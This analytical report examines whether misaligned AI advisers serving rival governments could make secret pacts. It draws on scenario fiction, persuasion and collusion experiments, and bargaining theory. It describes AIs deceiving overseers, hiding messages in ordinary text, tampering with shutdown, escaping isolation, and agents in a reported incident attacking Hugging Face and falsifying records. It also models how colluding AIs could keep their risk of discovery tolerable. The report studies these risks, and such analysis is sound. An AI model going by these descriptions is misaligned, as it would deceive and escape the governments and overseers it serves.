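Writers imagined such alliances during the Cold War. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines each manage the economy of one region of a united world. They deliberately make small errors that reduce their human opponents' influence, because they have concluded that humanity would be harmed without them. They don't need to bargain with one another because all four follow the same rule. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966; film 1970), the American computer that controls the nuclear missiles discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two computers demand a link, develop a language that their makers cannot follow, and launch missiles when the leaders cut the link. They then join forces and rule openly. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China have each built a computer to run a world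 war. One becomes conscious, links itself with the others into a single mind, and kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

### Scenarios without a pact

Most published scenarios about rival powers and AI contain no such alliance. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. AIs make a secret deal with each other in only one of the ten endings.

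The closest match in setting is their "Arms Race" scenario, in which the United States and China automate much of their military command. In one ending, war breaks out over Taiwan, retaliatory strikes launch within seconds, and commanders leave more and more decisions to AI systems that recommend both escalation and restraint. The leaders rely on AI as heavily as those in AI 2027, but each AI stays on its own side. The danger comes from the speed of the war and from leaders' gambles, such as the Chinese president's order to strike American datacentres. In the other ending, the leaders back away from a nuclear confrontation and make a truce themselves, with auditors from outside both countries. China also steals American models in this scenario, but it fears tampering and does not put them directly into its military operations, whereas DeepCent's staff in the 2026 scenario are much less careful.

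Only one AI causes trouble in "Diplomacy". A user tells an assistant called Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, and it copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by phishing and theft. Its developer, the US military's Cyber Command and the big cloud companies shut it down together. Özcan and colleagues assume that the AI is weak enough to catch, and it has no ally like Deep-1 to shelter it. This first warning leads to a safety summit and a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents, so the humans start cooperating before the AIs do.

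The remaining scenarios lack a capable AI on one or both sides. In "Plateau", AI progress stalls. In "Big AI", China falls behind. Three American companies do coordinate their threats to withdraw services from Europe, but this is collusion among humans.

The exception is the "Loss of Control" ending of "Take-off". By 2030 American and Chinese AIs run whole organisations in which humans only approve their recommendations. Most of the AIs are misaligned, but their goals differ. Fearing mutual destruction, they avoid open conflict and negotiate in secret for months. They agree to build a successor called Descendent, whose goals will be a weighted compromise of theirs, and take six weeks to work out how to make it keep to those goals. A few of the AIs still care about people, so Descendent leaves humans a network of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America.

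The AIs in this scenario need no decoy treaty because they already control the economy and the weapons. They have to hide their plans only until early 2032, when they kill dozens of political and business leaders with drones in a single day. The scenario closely resembles AI 2027, but the two projects were in contact. The Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, and Steven thanks Juijn for comments on the 2026 scenario.

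Tabletop exercises offer a different kind of evidence, because the players can surprise the designers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent governments and technology companies racing to build AI that would radically transform society. Several teams often succeed at about the same time, which would leave the world with more than one very powerful AI. Companies tend to side with their own country, and the losing bloc often uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events.

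None of the twelve recurring patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list is a pact between AIs. This is weak evidence about how likely such a pact would be, because the teams in these games represent states and companies, and the AIs are what they compete for. The deception is among humans, who often cheat on agreements to slow down. The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario, Chinese leaders think a treaty gives them something like this guarantee, but they lose power in both.

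A few writers expect rival AIs to remain rivals. *Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026), a paper on the open repository Zenodo, puts the probability that several superintelligent AIs will coexist in sustained strategic competition at 55 to 65 per cent. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so this estimate is mostly opinion. Competition also would not rule out collusion. In AI 2027's race ending, the two AIs help each other while running opposing armies.

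### The six assumptions

The collusion scenarios share six assumptions:

1. **Reliance:** Leaders depend so heavily on their AI advisers that the advisers can shape what their governments know and do.
2. **Divergent goals:** At least one adviser is misaligned and wants something that its government would not knowingly give it.
3. **Contact:** The AIs can recognise each other as possible partners and exchange proposals through a hidden channel.
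4. **Gain:** Each AI expects to do better from the pact than from its outside option, such as fighting on or reporting the other AI.
5. **Binding:** The AIs have some way to keep each other from breaking the pact once it no longer suits one of them.
6. **Concealment:** At least one government fails to discover the pact while it could still stop it.

A story that needs all six is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because a more capable AI would be more useful to leaders and also better at making contact, binding its partner and hiding the result. The scenarios also need the assumptions in different forms:

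| | Race ending of AI 2027 | Slowdown ending of AI 2027 | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Both governments rely on disloyal AIs | Both rely on AIs, but only China's is disloyal | China and Agent-4's host governments rely on disloyal AIs |
| Divergent goals | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Contact | Needed, but left unexplained | A deniable offer, perhaps through euphemisms in public text | Conversations inside DeepCent, then a direct message to Elara-3 |
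| Gain | Help against the humans, and no fight between the AIs | A share of space for DeepCent-2, and China's government for Safer-4 | Three quarters of space for Agent-4 and Deep-2, and no war for Elara-3 |
| Binding | Nothing for about a year, then Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 on special chips | Mutual dependence and closed datacentres, then Consensus-1 |
| Concealment | From both governments | From China | From China and the host governments |

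## Why leaders on both sides would let AIs steer the talks

A secret deal between two AI advisers would achieve little if their governments ignored them. The scenarios therefore depend on leaders relying heavily on AI before the bargaining starts, which happens without anyone deciding to hand over power. In AI 2027, leaders come to rely on Agent-5 this heavily within a few months.

Agent-5 begins by reassuring OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, which is easy because its members decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. Agent-5 has the company's emails and chat logs, so it knows what evidence would alarm them and makes sure none appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a fake tool for reading a model's internal workings, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts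 are benign.

By December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 through a charming video avatar, and almost all of them do for hours a day. Its advice is excellent, and it mostly follows the rules. It gains influence by slanting that advice a little and by trading favours, perhaps telling one politician what a certain senator wants and suggesting they work together. Officials must still approve the big decisions, but by mid-2028 they nearly always accept its recommendations.

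Real leaders often ignore good advisers, and the President in the slowdown ending decides for himself to race. But he chooses from a list of options that Safer-3 wrote. A disloyal adviser could have left the compromise with China off the list or made it look hopeless.

### Speed and the cost of abstaining

Safer-3 runs as 400,000 copies, each thinking 75 times faster than a human. It keeps reports ready on the 100 questions it expects its users to ask. It can answer other questions about 100 times faster than the best human analysts, so a report that would take them a week arrives in under two hours. A minister who waits for the analysts' report has to explain the delay to colleagues who have already read Safer-3's.

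Diplomats already complain of having too much to read. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel from that year at which Gabriela Ramos described the work behind UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The work involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries, and she would have liked more help from AI. Arms talks involve fewer parties, but negotiators have much less time in a crisis.

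Officials in AI 2027 who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it, and colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 puts the same pressure on whole countries, warning leaders that they will soon fall behind those who accept it if they turn it down. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes a milder version of this argument to the US State Department. It predicts that AI will shorten reaction times over the next five years and reduce the influence of any foreign service that lags behind, but that it will remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term.

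Governments have strong reasons to distrust an AI built by a foreign country or a private company. In AI 2027, even Chinese leaders don't fully trust their own AIs at first. DeepCent-2 wins them over by doing useful work for the military and the government and producing much convincing evidence that it is trustworthy. They never come to trust American AI or American warnings about their own AI, which helps DeepCent-2. Distrust of foreign AI can therefore protect a government from its rival's adviser while leaving it vulnerable to its own.

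China and the United States can shut Agent-4 down because each has another capable model to use. Countries without a strong AI of their own are in a weaker position. The governments that take in Agent-4 do not fully trust it, but they trust the United States even less.

### An ordinary lobbyist would do

AI 2027 has an appendix on "superpersuasion", the idea that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues are not sure this is possible, but they argue that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying to promote the claim that it is safe, which many important people already believe. Those people also have voters, jobs and China to worry about.

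The comparison with a corporate lobbyist seems too modest, because no lobbyist advises the cabinet, the generals and the leaders of Congress all at once while knowing what each has said in private. Kastner, who wrote a related scenario in which Agent-5 helps a chief executive rise to political power, gives a more plausible minimum. He tentatively thinks an AI would have a good chance if it matched the best human politicians, knew what everyone involved wanted, and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. He adds that it matters that the chief executive starts with some power.

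Leaders may be tempted to defer to an AI on every question of strategy less because it persuades them than because it is so competent. A reader suggested this in a comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post by someone who has run the AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises. If the reader is right, teaching officials to resist clever arguments would help very little, because each piece of good advice on a small matter gives them another sound reason to accept the AI's advice on a large one.

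Giving more people a say might be a better safeguard. Reagan liked Nitze's compromise in 1982 until the Pentagon objected, and the Pentagon had its own experts and its own view of the missiles. Agent-5 avoids this check by advising every department, so an official who asks another ministry for a second opinion may just hear from another copy of Agent-5. Legislatures can also be slow. In the slowdown ending, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, but the Vice President replies that Congress could never keep up, and most voters accept this.

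This works only if one model advises most of the government. If the foreign and defence ministries used unrelated models from different companies, it would be harder for one disloyal adviser to control what both ministries heard.

### Three degrees of reliance

Governments can rely on AI to very different degrees, and collusion doesn't always need the highest:

| What the AI does | Who decides | Collusion this allows |
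|---|---|---|
| **Drafting and research:** it summarises intelligence, translates, and writes text for officials to edit | Officials choose the policy and use the AI's facts | Two AIs each exaggerate the threat from the other side and so keep an arms race going |
| **Recommending positions:** it tells leaders what to offer, refuse and sign | Leaders approve, usually following the advice | Two AIs with a secret pact each steer their own government towards it |
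| **Bargaining directly:** it exchanges proposals with the rival's AI and works out the details with it | Leaders approve a finished package | Two AIs write a decoy treaty and build the co-designed successor that enforces it |

At the summit in the slowdown ending, the AIs' role is closest to recommending positions, since human delegates still do the talking. But the AIs there and in the 2026 scenario make secret deals without asking permission to talk to each other. So banning direct bargaining between AIs would not prevent a pact if they could find a hidden channel.

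Such a ban would make the pact much harder to carry out. The two AIs cannot build and install Consensus-1 without their governments' consent. If a government let its AI recommend a treaty but had people design the enforcement machinery, the AIs would lose their main commitment device.

### What governments use AI for now

Most of the documented use is for drafting and research. The US State Department received $18.2 million to introduce generative AI across the Foreign Service, mainly for writing and research such as preparing diplomatic cables, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The department has its own chatbot, StateChat. CDO Magazine reports that the department also plans to use AI agents for administrative work and crisis response, and to put AI on classified networks. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform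 called GenAI.mil to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

Other tools come closer to recommending positions. ADST, the association that collected the oral histories of Nitze's walk, has a tool in testing called Negot[AI]tor that uses those histories and published diplomatic records to suggest negotiating strategies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position in the war in Ukraine, to look for terms both might accept. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the center, told Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) that it is very hard to know why a model reaches a particular result. A leader who followed such a model's advice might therefore be unable to find out the reasons for it.

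Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* summarises a session in which German officials described tools to support negotiators at the UN climate talks. China publishes much less about its own systems. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. They did so despite distrust of foreign AI.

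In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy to the Americans, said that a negotiator can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position and support it with stronger arguments. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he didn't say whether he had done this in the talks on Ukraine. He also stressed that people must check what the AI produces, according to Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам* (2026). He was speaking at an AI conference held by Sberbank, which develops AI models, so he had some reason to be enthusiastic.

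These accounts show that the first step is already routine and that some negotiators want to take the next one, though none describes an AI bargaining with another government's AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* warns that diplomats who depend on such tools could lose some of their ability to write, analyse and think under pressure, which would make it harder to go back to working without them.

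### Can AI out-argue experts?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

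The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AIs raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions still lost. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

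The AIs' advantage came from the amount of information they could supply. They answered almost instantly with messages of about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AIs did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were very bad at noticing when a partner had made things up. A leader who insisted on short memos could remove some of this advantage, but an AI as persuasive as a champion debater could still mislead them in a short memo.

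The results do not apply directly to a president. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about questions they did not have to decide, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The AIs' lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

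Both effects had also faded five to ten months later, the AIs' from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' to almost nothing. An adviser that briefs a leader every morning doesn't need the effect of one conversation to last that long, but no one has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### Can AI negotiate and handle a crisis?

Persuading a leader is different from getting good terms from a rival. In a 2025 competition led by researchers at MIT, entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some negotiators used prompt injection, slipping instructions to the other side's AI in the hope that it would follow them. Governments therefore have good reason to hesitate before connecting their advisers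 to a rival's.

Crisis simulations are more worrying. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give way, even under severe pressure. Stronger models released since then might behave differently. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, so the games are weak evidence of what they would recommend to a human who had to live with the consequences. But a government that saw its own system play this way would probably hesitate to let it handle a standoff with a nuclear power.

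## Whether the two AIs could recognise each other and make contact

Collusion requires at least one of the two advisers to be misaligned, so relying on an AI adviser does not by itself expose a government to it. The race ending of AI 2027 requires both to be misaligned, while the slowdown ending requires only one, plus a loyal adviser whose government is willing to make a deal. How likely either case is depends on whether the same causes of misalignment are present in both countries.

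### The odds that both are misaligned

Nobody knows how likely an advanced AI adviser is to be misaligned. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the two has a 30 per cent chance. If the causes are independent, both are misaligned in 9 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If the cause is shared, the figure can be as high as 30 per cent, because whatever spoils one adviser spoils the other too. The table adds a case halfway between, with a correlation of 0.5:

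| | Independent causes | Partly shared causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both misaligned | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Only one misaligned | 42% | 21% | 0% |
| Neither misaligned | 49% | 59.5% | 70% |

A shared cause of misalignment makes the pact in the race ending more likely and the pact in the slowdown ending less likely. It also means that misalignment in a rival's adviser is evidence of misalignment in a government's own. If Washington learned that Beijing's adviser was misaligned, the chance that its own was too would stay at 30 per cent with independent causes, but rise to 65 per cent with partly shared ones.

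In AI 2027, the two companies' AIs are misaligned for largely the same reasons. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part of it is meant to instil honesty. Outside a few subjects where claims can be checked, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Any company that rushed to train its models this way would risk the same result. DeepCent is also rushing, and Chinese spies have given it the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

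Real models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence that misalignment would be correlated too, because wrong answers on a test are very different from disloyal goals.

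Steven, who wrote the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, expects more variety. He argues that having more leading companies makes it more likely both that at least one builds an aligned AI and that at least one builds a misaligned one. In his scenario, Elaris builds an aligned AI and OpenBrain builds a misaligned one within a few months. He admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

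### Shared ancestry

Two models have shared ancestry if they derive partly from the same weights or from each other's outputs. This is possible in AI 2027 because DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2, which it has deployed and trained further by August 2027. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues never say that DeepCent-2 descends from Agent-2, and they mention that the company will have to train its own models from then on.

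The lineage of the American models is clearer. According to a note in the slowdown ending, Safer-1 builds on Agent-2's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If DeepCent also kept building on Agent-2, then Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 are distantly related, though only Safer-4 is loyal. In the 2026 scenario the relationship is explicit, because Deep-1 is an adapted Agent-2 and Agent-4 comes from the same OpenBrain line.

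Related models may find each other easier to predict. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its secret research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, and they contradict each other only when asked about details. If that is realistic, two related advisers might both play down the same risk without any contact, but they would still have to communicate to divide up space or design a treaty.

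Real developers have accused rivals of a less direct kind of inheritance called distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. DeepSeek replied that September, in material published with its paper in *Nature*, that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, since the accuser holds the account records.

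An AI trained on a rival's outputs would probably have less in common with it than one built from a copy of its weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Misaligned behaviour could spread between models in a similar way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights, so if a company trains its own model on a foreign model's outputs, its model might pick up the visible habits but not the hidden ones.

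### How one AI could see through the other

DeepCent-2 sees through Agent-5 because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. This is a reasonable basis for suspicion but poor confirmation, because a misaligned adviser and a loyal one sincerely worried about the enemy might both urge generals to give AI control of more weapons.

Suppose, again for illustration, that DeepCent-2 starts with a 30 per cent suspicion, and that a misaligned adviser would give such advice 80 per cent of the time and a loyal one 20 per cent. Out of 100 advisers, 24 misaligned and 14 loyal ones would give it. Hearing the advice should raise DeepCent-2's suspicion to about 63 per cent, which still leaves more than a one in three chance of approaching a loyal AI. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 87 per cent. But most of what a rival's adviser does serves one strategy,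 so the signs would rarely be independent.

Deep-1 has a much safer way to make contact in the 2026 scenario, because it holds Agent-4's weights. It can question copies of Agent-4 in secret and presumably delete them if it dislikes the answers. A government that gives its adviser a stolen rival model to study therefore also lets the adviser talk privately with a possible accomplice.

Safety tests could have the same effect. When the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, each receives the other's complete memory banks and logs, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. To prevent collusion, officials isolate the copies involved from other copies of the same AI. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. If both had been misaligned, each might have discovered that the other was too, and had a reason to report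 favourably on it.

A mistaken approach could be disastrous for the AI that makes it. A loyal adviser would report the offer, and its government could warn the other government or tell its own AI to play along and collect proof. In both scenarios where the American AI is loyal, it reports the offer, but the White House would rather profit from the betrayal than expose it.

DeepCent-2 also has less to lose by July 2028 than it might seem. When the Americans gave their warning at the June summit and asked to examine DeepCent-2's weights, Chinese leaders suspected a ruse. They later had older models build and run tests that Safer-4 had designed, and DeepCent-2 passed. They would probably have taken a second American accusation in July for another ruse.

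### Where they could make contact

The negotiation is the most obvious place for the two AIs to make contact. If each adviser drafts its own side's proposals and analyses the other side's, the two already exchange text through their governments, even if only humans speak in the room. Messages would be easier to hide in joint technical groups. Two governments that want to verify a treaty must agree on test procedures, data formats and inspection software, and few officials would read everything their systems exchanged about these.

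The two AIs could communicate through public text even if their governments weren't talking. Each side's adviser would read the other side's speeches, research papers and software as part of its job. This would suit DeepCent-2, which runs in a closed zone that China has cut off from outside networks. Espionage could also carry messages, since an intercepted document may go straight to the adviser that analyses intelligence. On any of these routes, the messages could be hidden in ordinary-looking text.

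But the other AI has to notice the message. A driver who hopes to bribe a police officer may ask whether they could settle the fine on the spot. A corrupt officer can recognise this as an offer, and an honest one can take it as an innocent question, but only because driver and officer both know how bribes work. Two AIs from rival countries may have no such shared convention, and hints that are easier to deny are also easier to miss. An adviser that is looking for hints may also mistake a clumsy translation for one. Shared ancestry might help, because each AI could guess how it would have phrased the offer itself.

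In AI 2027, American intelligence agencies worry in August 2027 that a rogue AI could escape and ally with a foreign adversary. They plan an emergency shutdown for any datacentre where something looks suspicious. This might stop an AI from escaping, but it would do little to stop one that stayed in its job and corresponded with the adversary's AI.

### Experiments on collusion and mutual protection

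AI agents can collude in simulated markets without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of one OpenAI model set prices for competing firms. The copies could see past prices but could not send messages, and they soon charged more than the competitive price. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions. Communication seems to make collusion easier. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues reported that AI sellers in a simulated auction market colluded more when they could message each other.

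A test by the company Andon Labs in early 2026 more closely resembles the case of rival advisers. Models from several developers ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email each other. They were instructed to do whatever it took to make money, with no mention of cartels. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices, and competitors went along with it.

These agents had different principals but did not betray them, since each simulated business gained from the higher prices at its customers' expense. The market experiments therefore support the assumption that AIs can coordinate, but provide little evidence about whether they would be disloyal.

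Some models act against their operator's wishes to protect another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models from American and Chinese developers tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI being shut down. Without being told to protect it, some models inflated the other AI's test scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy its weights elsewhere. But both AIs worked for the same operator, and the threatened AI did not ask for help, so the experiment did not test whether two AIs would make a deal.

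### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned contact between AI agents happened in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises could not be solved this way, and many agents began looking for ways to cheat.

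The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages there. Roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the exercises were scored.

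The agents made contact easily, and more than once. They had already been leaving messages in the store in June, but OpenAI erased these when it replaced the store on 6 July. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had started a message board. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of the first board, started a second, which became the main one. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One agent's reasoning included the words "We've found other agents!"

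The agents also understood each other surprisingly well. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that seemed to lack the context a stranger would need, yet other agents understood them immediately. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. This is some of the best evidence that shared ancestry would help AIs make contact, although the shared task may have helped these agents just as much.

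The agents came to trust each other almost as quickly. They passed on stolen passwords and took orders from others they knew only by a name on the board, though any agent could have used that name. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published keys for this. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was honest.

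Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Nobody had told the agents to collude, though an OpenAI researcher noted that their training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations.

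The incident is seriously limited as evidence about rival advisers. All of the agents came from one developer, OpenAI, which was also their principal. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had nearly the same goal, so they had little to bargain over, and they had no foreign government to fear. The incident therefore does not meet this report's definition of collusion between advisers. The channel was also unmonitored rather than disguised, and the agents tried to falsify their records to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read them.

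METR's account also has weaknesses. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover and was able to remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it.

None of these experiments or incidents involved AIs that advised opposing groups of people and secretly colluded against both. In the negotiation contest led by researchers at MIT, AIs on opposing sides communicated directly, but the contest measured how well they bargained, not whether they stayed loyal. A closer test would give models from different developers to two teams of human negotiators, let the models exchange drafts, and offer them something they could get only by betraying both teams.

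## When a secret pact would pay for both AIs

Two AI advisers that can communicate still need a reason to make a deal. In the race ending of AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AIs have different goals and so "aren't trivially allies", but they compromise because neither wants to fight the other. States have made peace for the same reason for centuries, and political scientists have worked out when that reason should be enough to prevent war.

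### Why fighting wastes what both sides want

James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is costly whoever wins, so both sides would do better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. In his example, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split, but either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30.

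More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cause losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. A prefers a peaceful split to war if A's share is above p − cA, and B prefers it if A's share is below p + cB. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example.

This result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side prefers a gamble for everything to a certain share with the same average value. The third is that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the third assumption seldom causes trouble, because the sides can add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction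 contracts without a war. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because two sides can always agree to draw lots, but the loser may then fight anyway.

This reasoning applies to AIs as well as states. Two AIs would also lose by fighting, since they could destroy each other's datacentres or alert the humans.

### A worked example

Gatlen, whose reply to AI 2027 calls the partnership implausible, doubts the two AIs' ability to enforce a deal more than their desire for one. He gives an example with made-up numbers in which a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 per cent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control.

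Gatlen suggests that they could draw lots instead, an idea credited to Alek Westover. The lottery would have an 80 per cent chance of deleting DeepCent's AI and a 20 per cent chance of deleting Agent-5, and the survivor would take everything. Each AI would double its chance of winning. They would also avoid the difficult work of blending their goals into one successor, though someone would still have to make sure that the loser was deleted.

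The calculations from here on are this report's extension of Gatlen's example. They assume that an AI values a 65 per cent share of the future as much as a 65 per cent chance of getting all of it. Agent-5 then needs at least 40 per cent of the future to accept a deal instead of fighting, and DeepCent's AI needs at least 10 per cent. Both therefore do better with any deal that gives Agent-5 between 40 and 90 per cent and DeepCent's AI the rest.

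John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here, each side gets half of the 50 points saved by not fighting, so Agent-5 ends up with 65 per cent (40 + 25) and DeepCent's AI with 35 per cent (10 + 25). The 80/20 lottery instead divides the savings in proportion to strength, which gives Agent-5 15 points more than Nash's solution.

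Suppose humans have a chance q of discovering the pact and shutting both AIs down, leaving them with nothing. Agent-5 will accept a share x only if (1 − q)x is at least 0.4, and DeepCent's AI will accept the rest only if (1 − q)(1 − x) is at least 0.1. Adding the two conditions gives 1 − q ≥ 0.5, so no split can satisfy both AIs once q exceeds 50 per cent.

| Chance of discovery | Shares for Agent-5 that both accept | Nash split |
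|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40–90% | 65/35 |
| 20% | 50–87.5% | 69/31 |
| 40% | 67–83% | 75/25 |
| 50% | 80% only | 80/20 |
| Above 50% | None | None |

If the AIs had settled on a 65/35 split without allowing for discovery, Agent-5 would drop out once the chance of discovery, q, passed about 38 per cent, because 0.65 × 0.62 is roughly the 0.4 it could expect without a pact. DeepCent's AI would stay in until about 71 per cent. Agent-5, the stronger AI, has more to lose, so a rising risk of discovery pushes the split in its favour. An 80/20 split would keep both AIs in the pact at a higher risk of discovery than any other split.

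The limit is 50 per cent because a fight has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs. A pact only spares them that risk, so it cannot be worth making if the risk of discovery is greater. If Agent-5 were so strong that a fight had only a 1 per cent chance of destroying both, a 2 per cent risk of discovery would rule out every split.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* notes that bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. By 2028 Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2, but a fight could still harm it because DeepCent-2 has a nuclear power behind it. Gatlen thinks DeepCent-2 might get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb datacentres, or persuade the world to shut both AIs down. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is a roughly 70 per cent chance that DeepCent-2 has enough leverage to make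 a deal better than competition, if negotiating had no downside.

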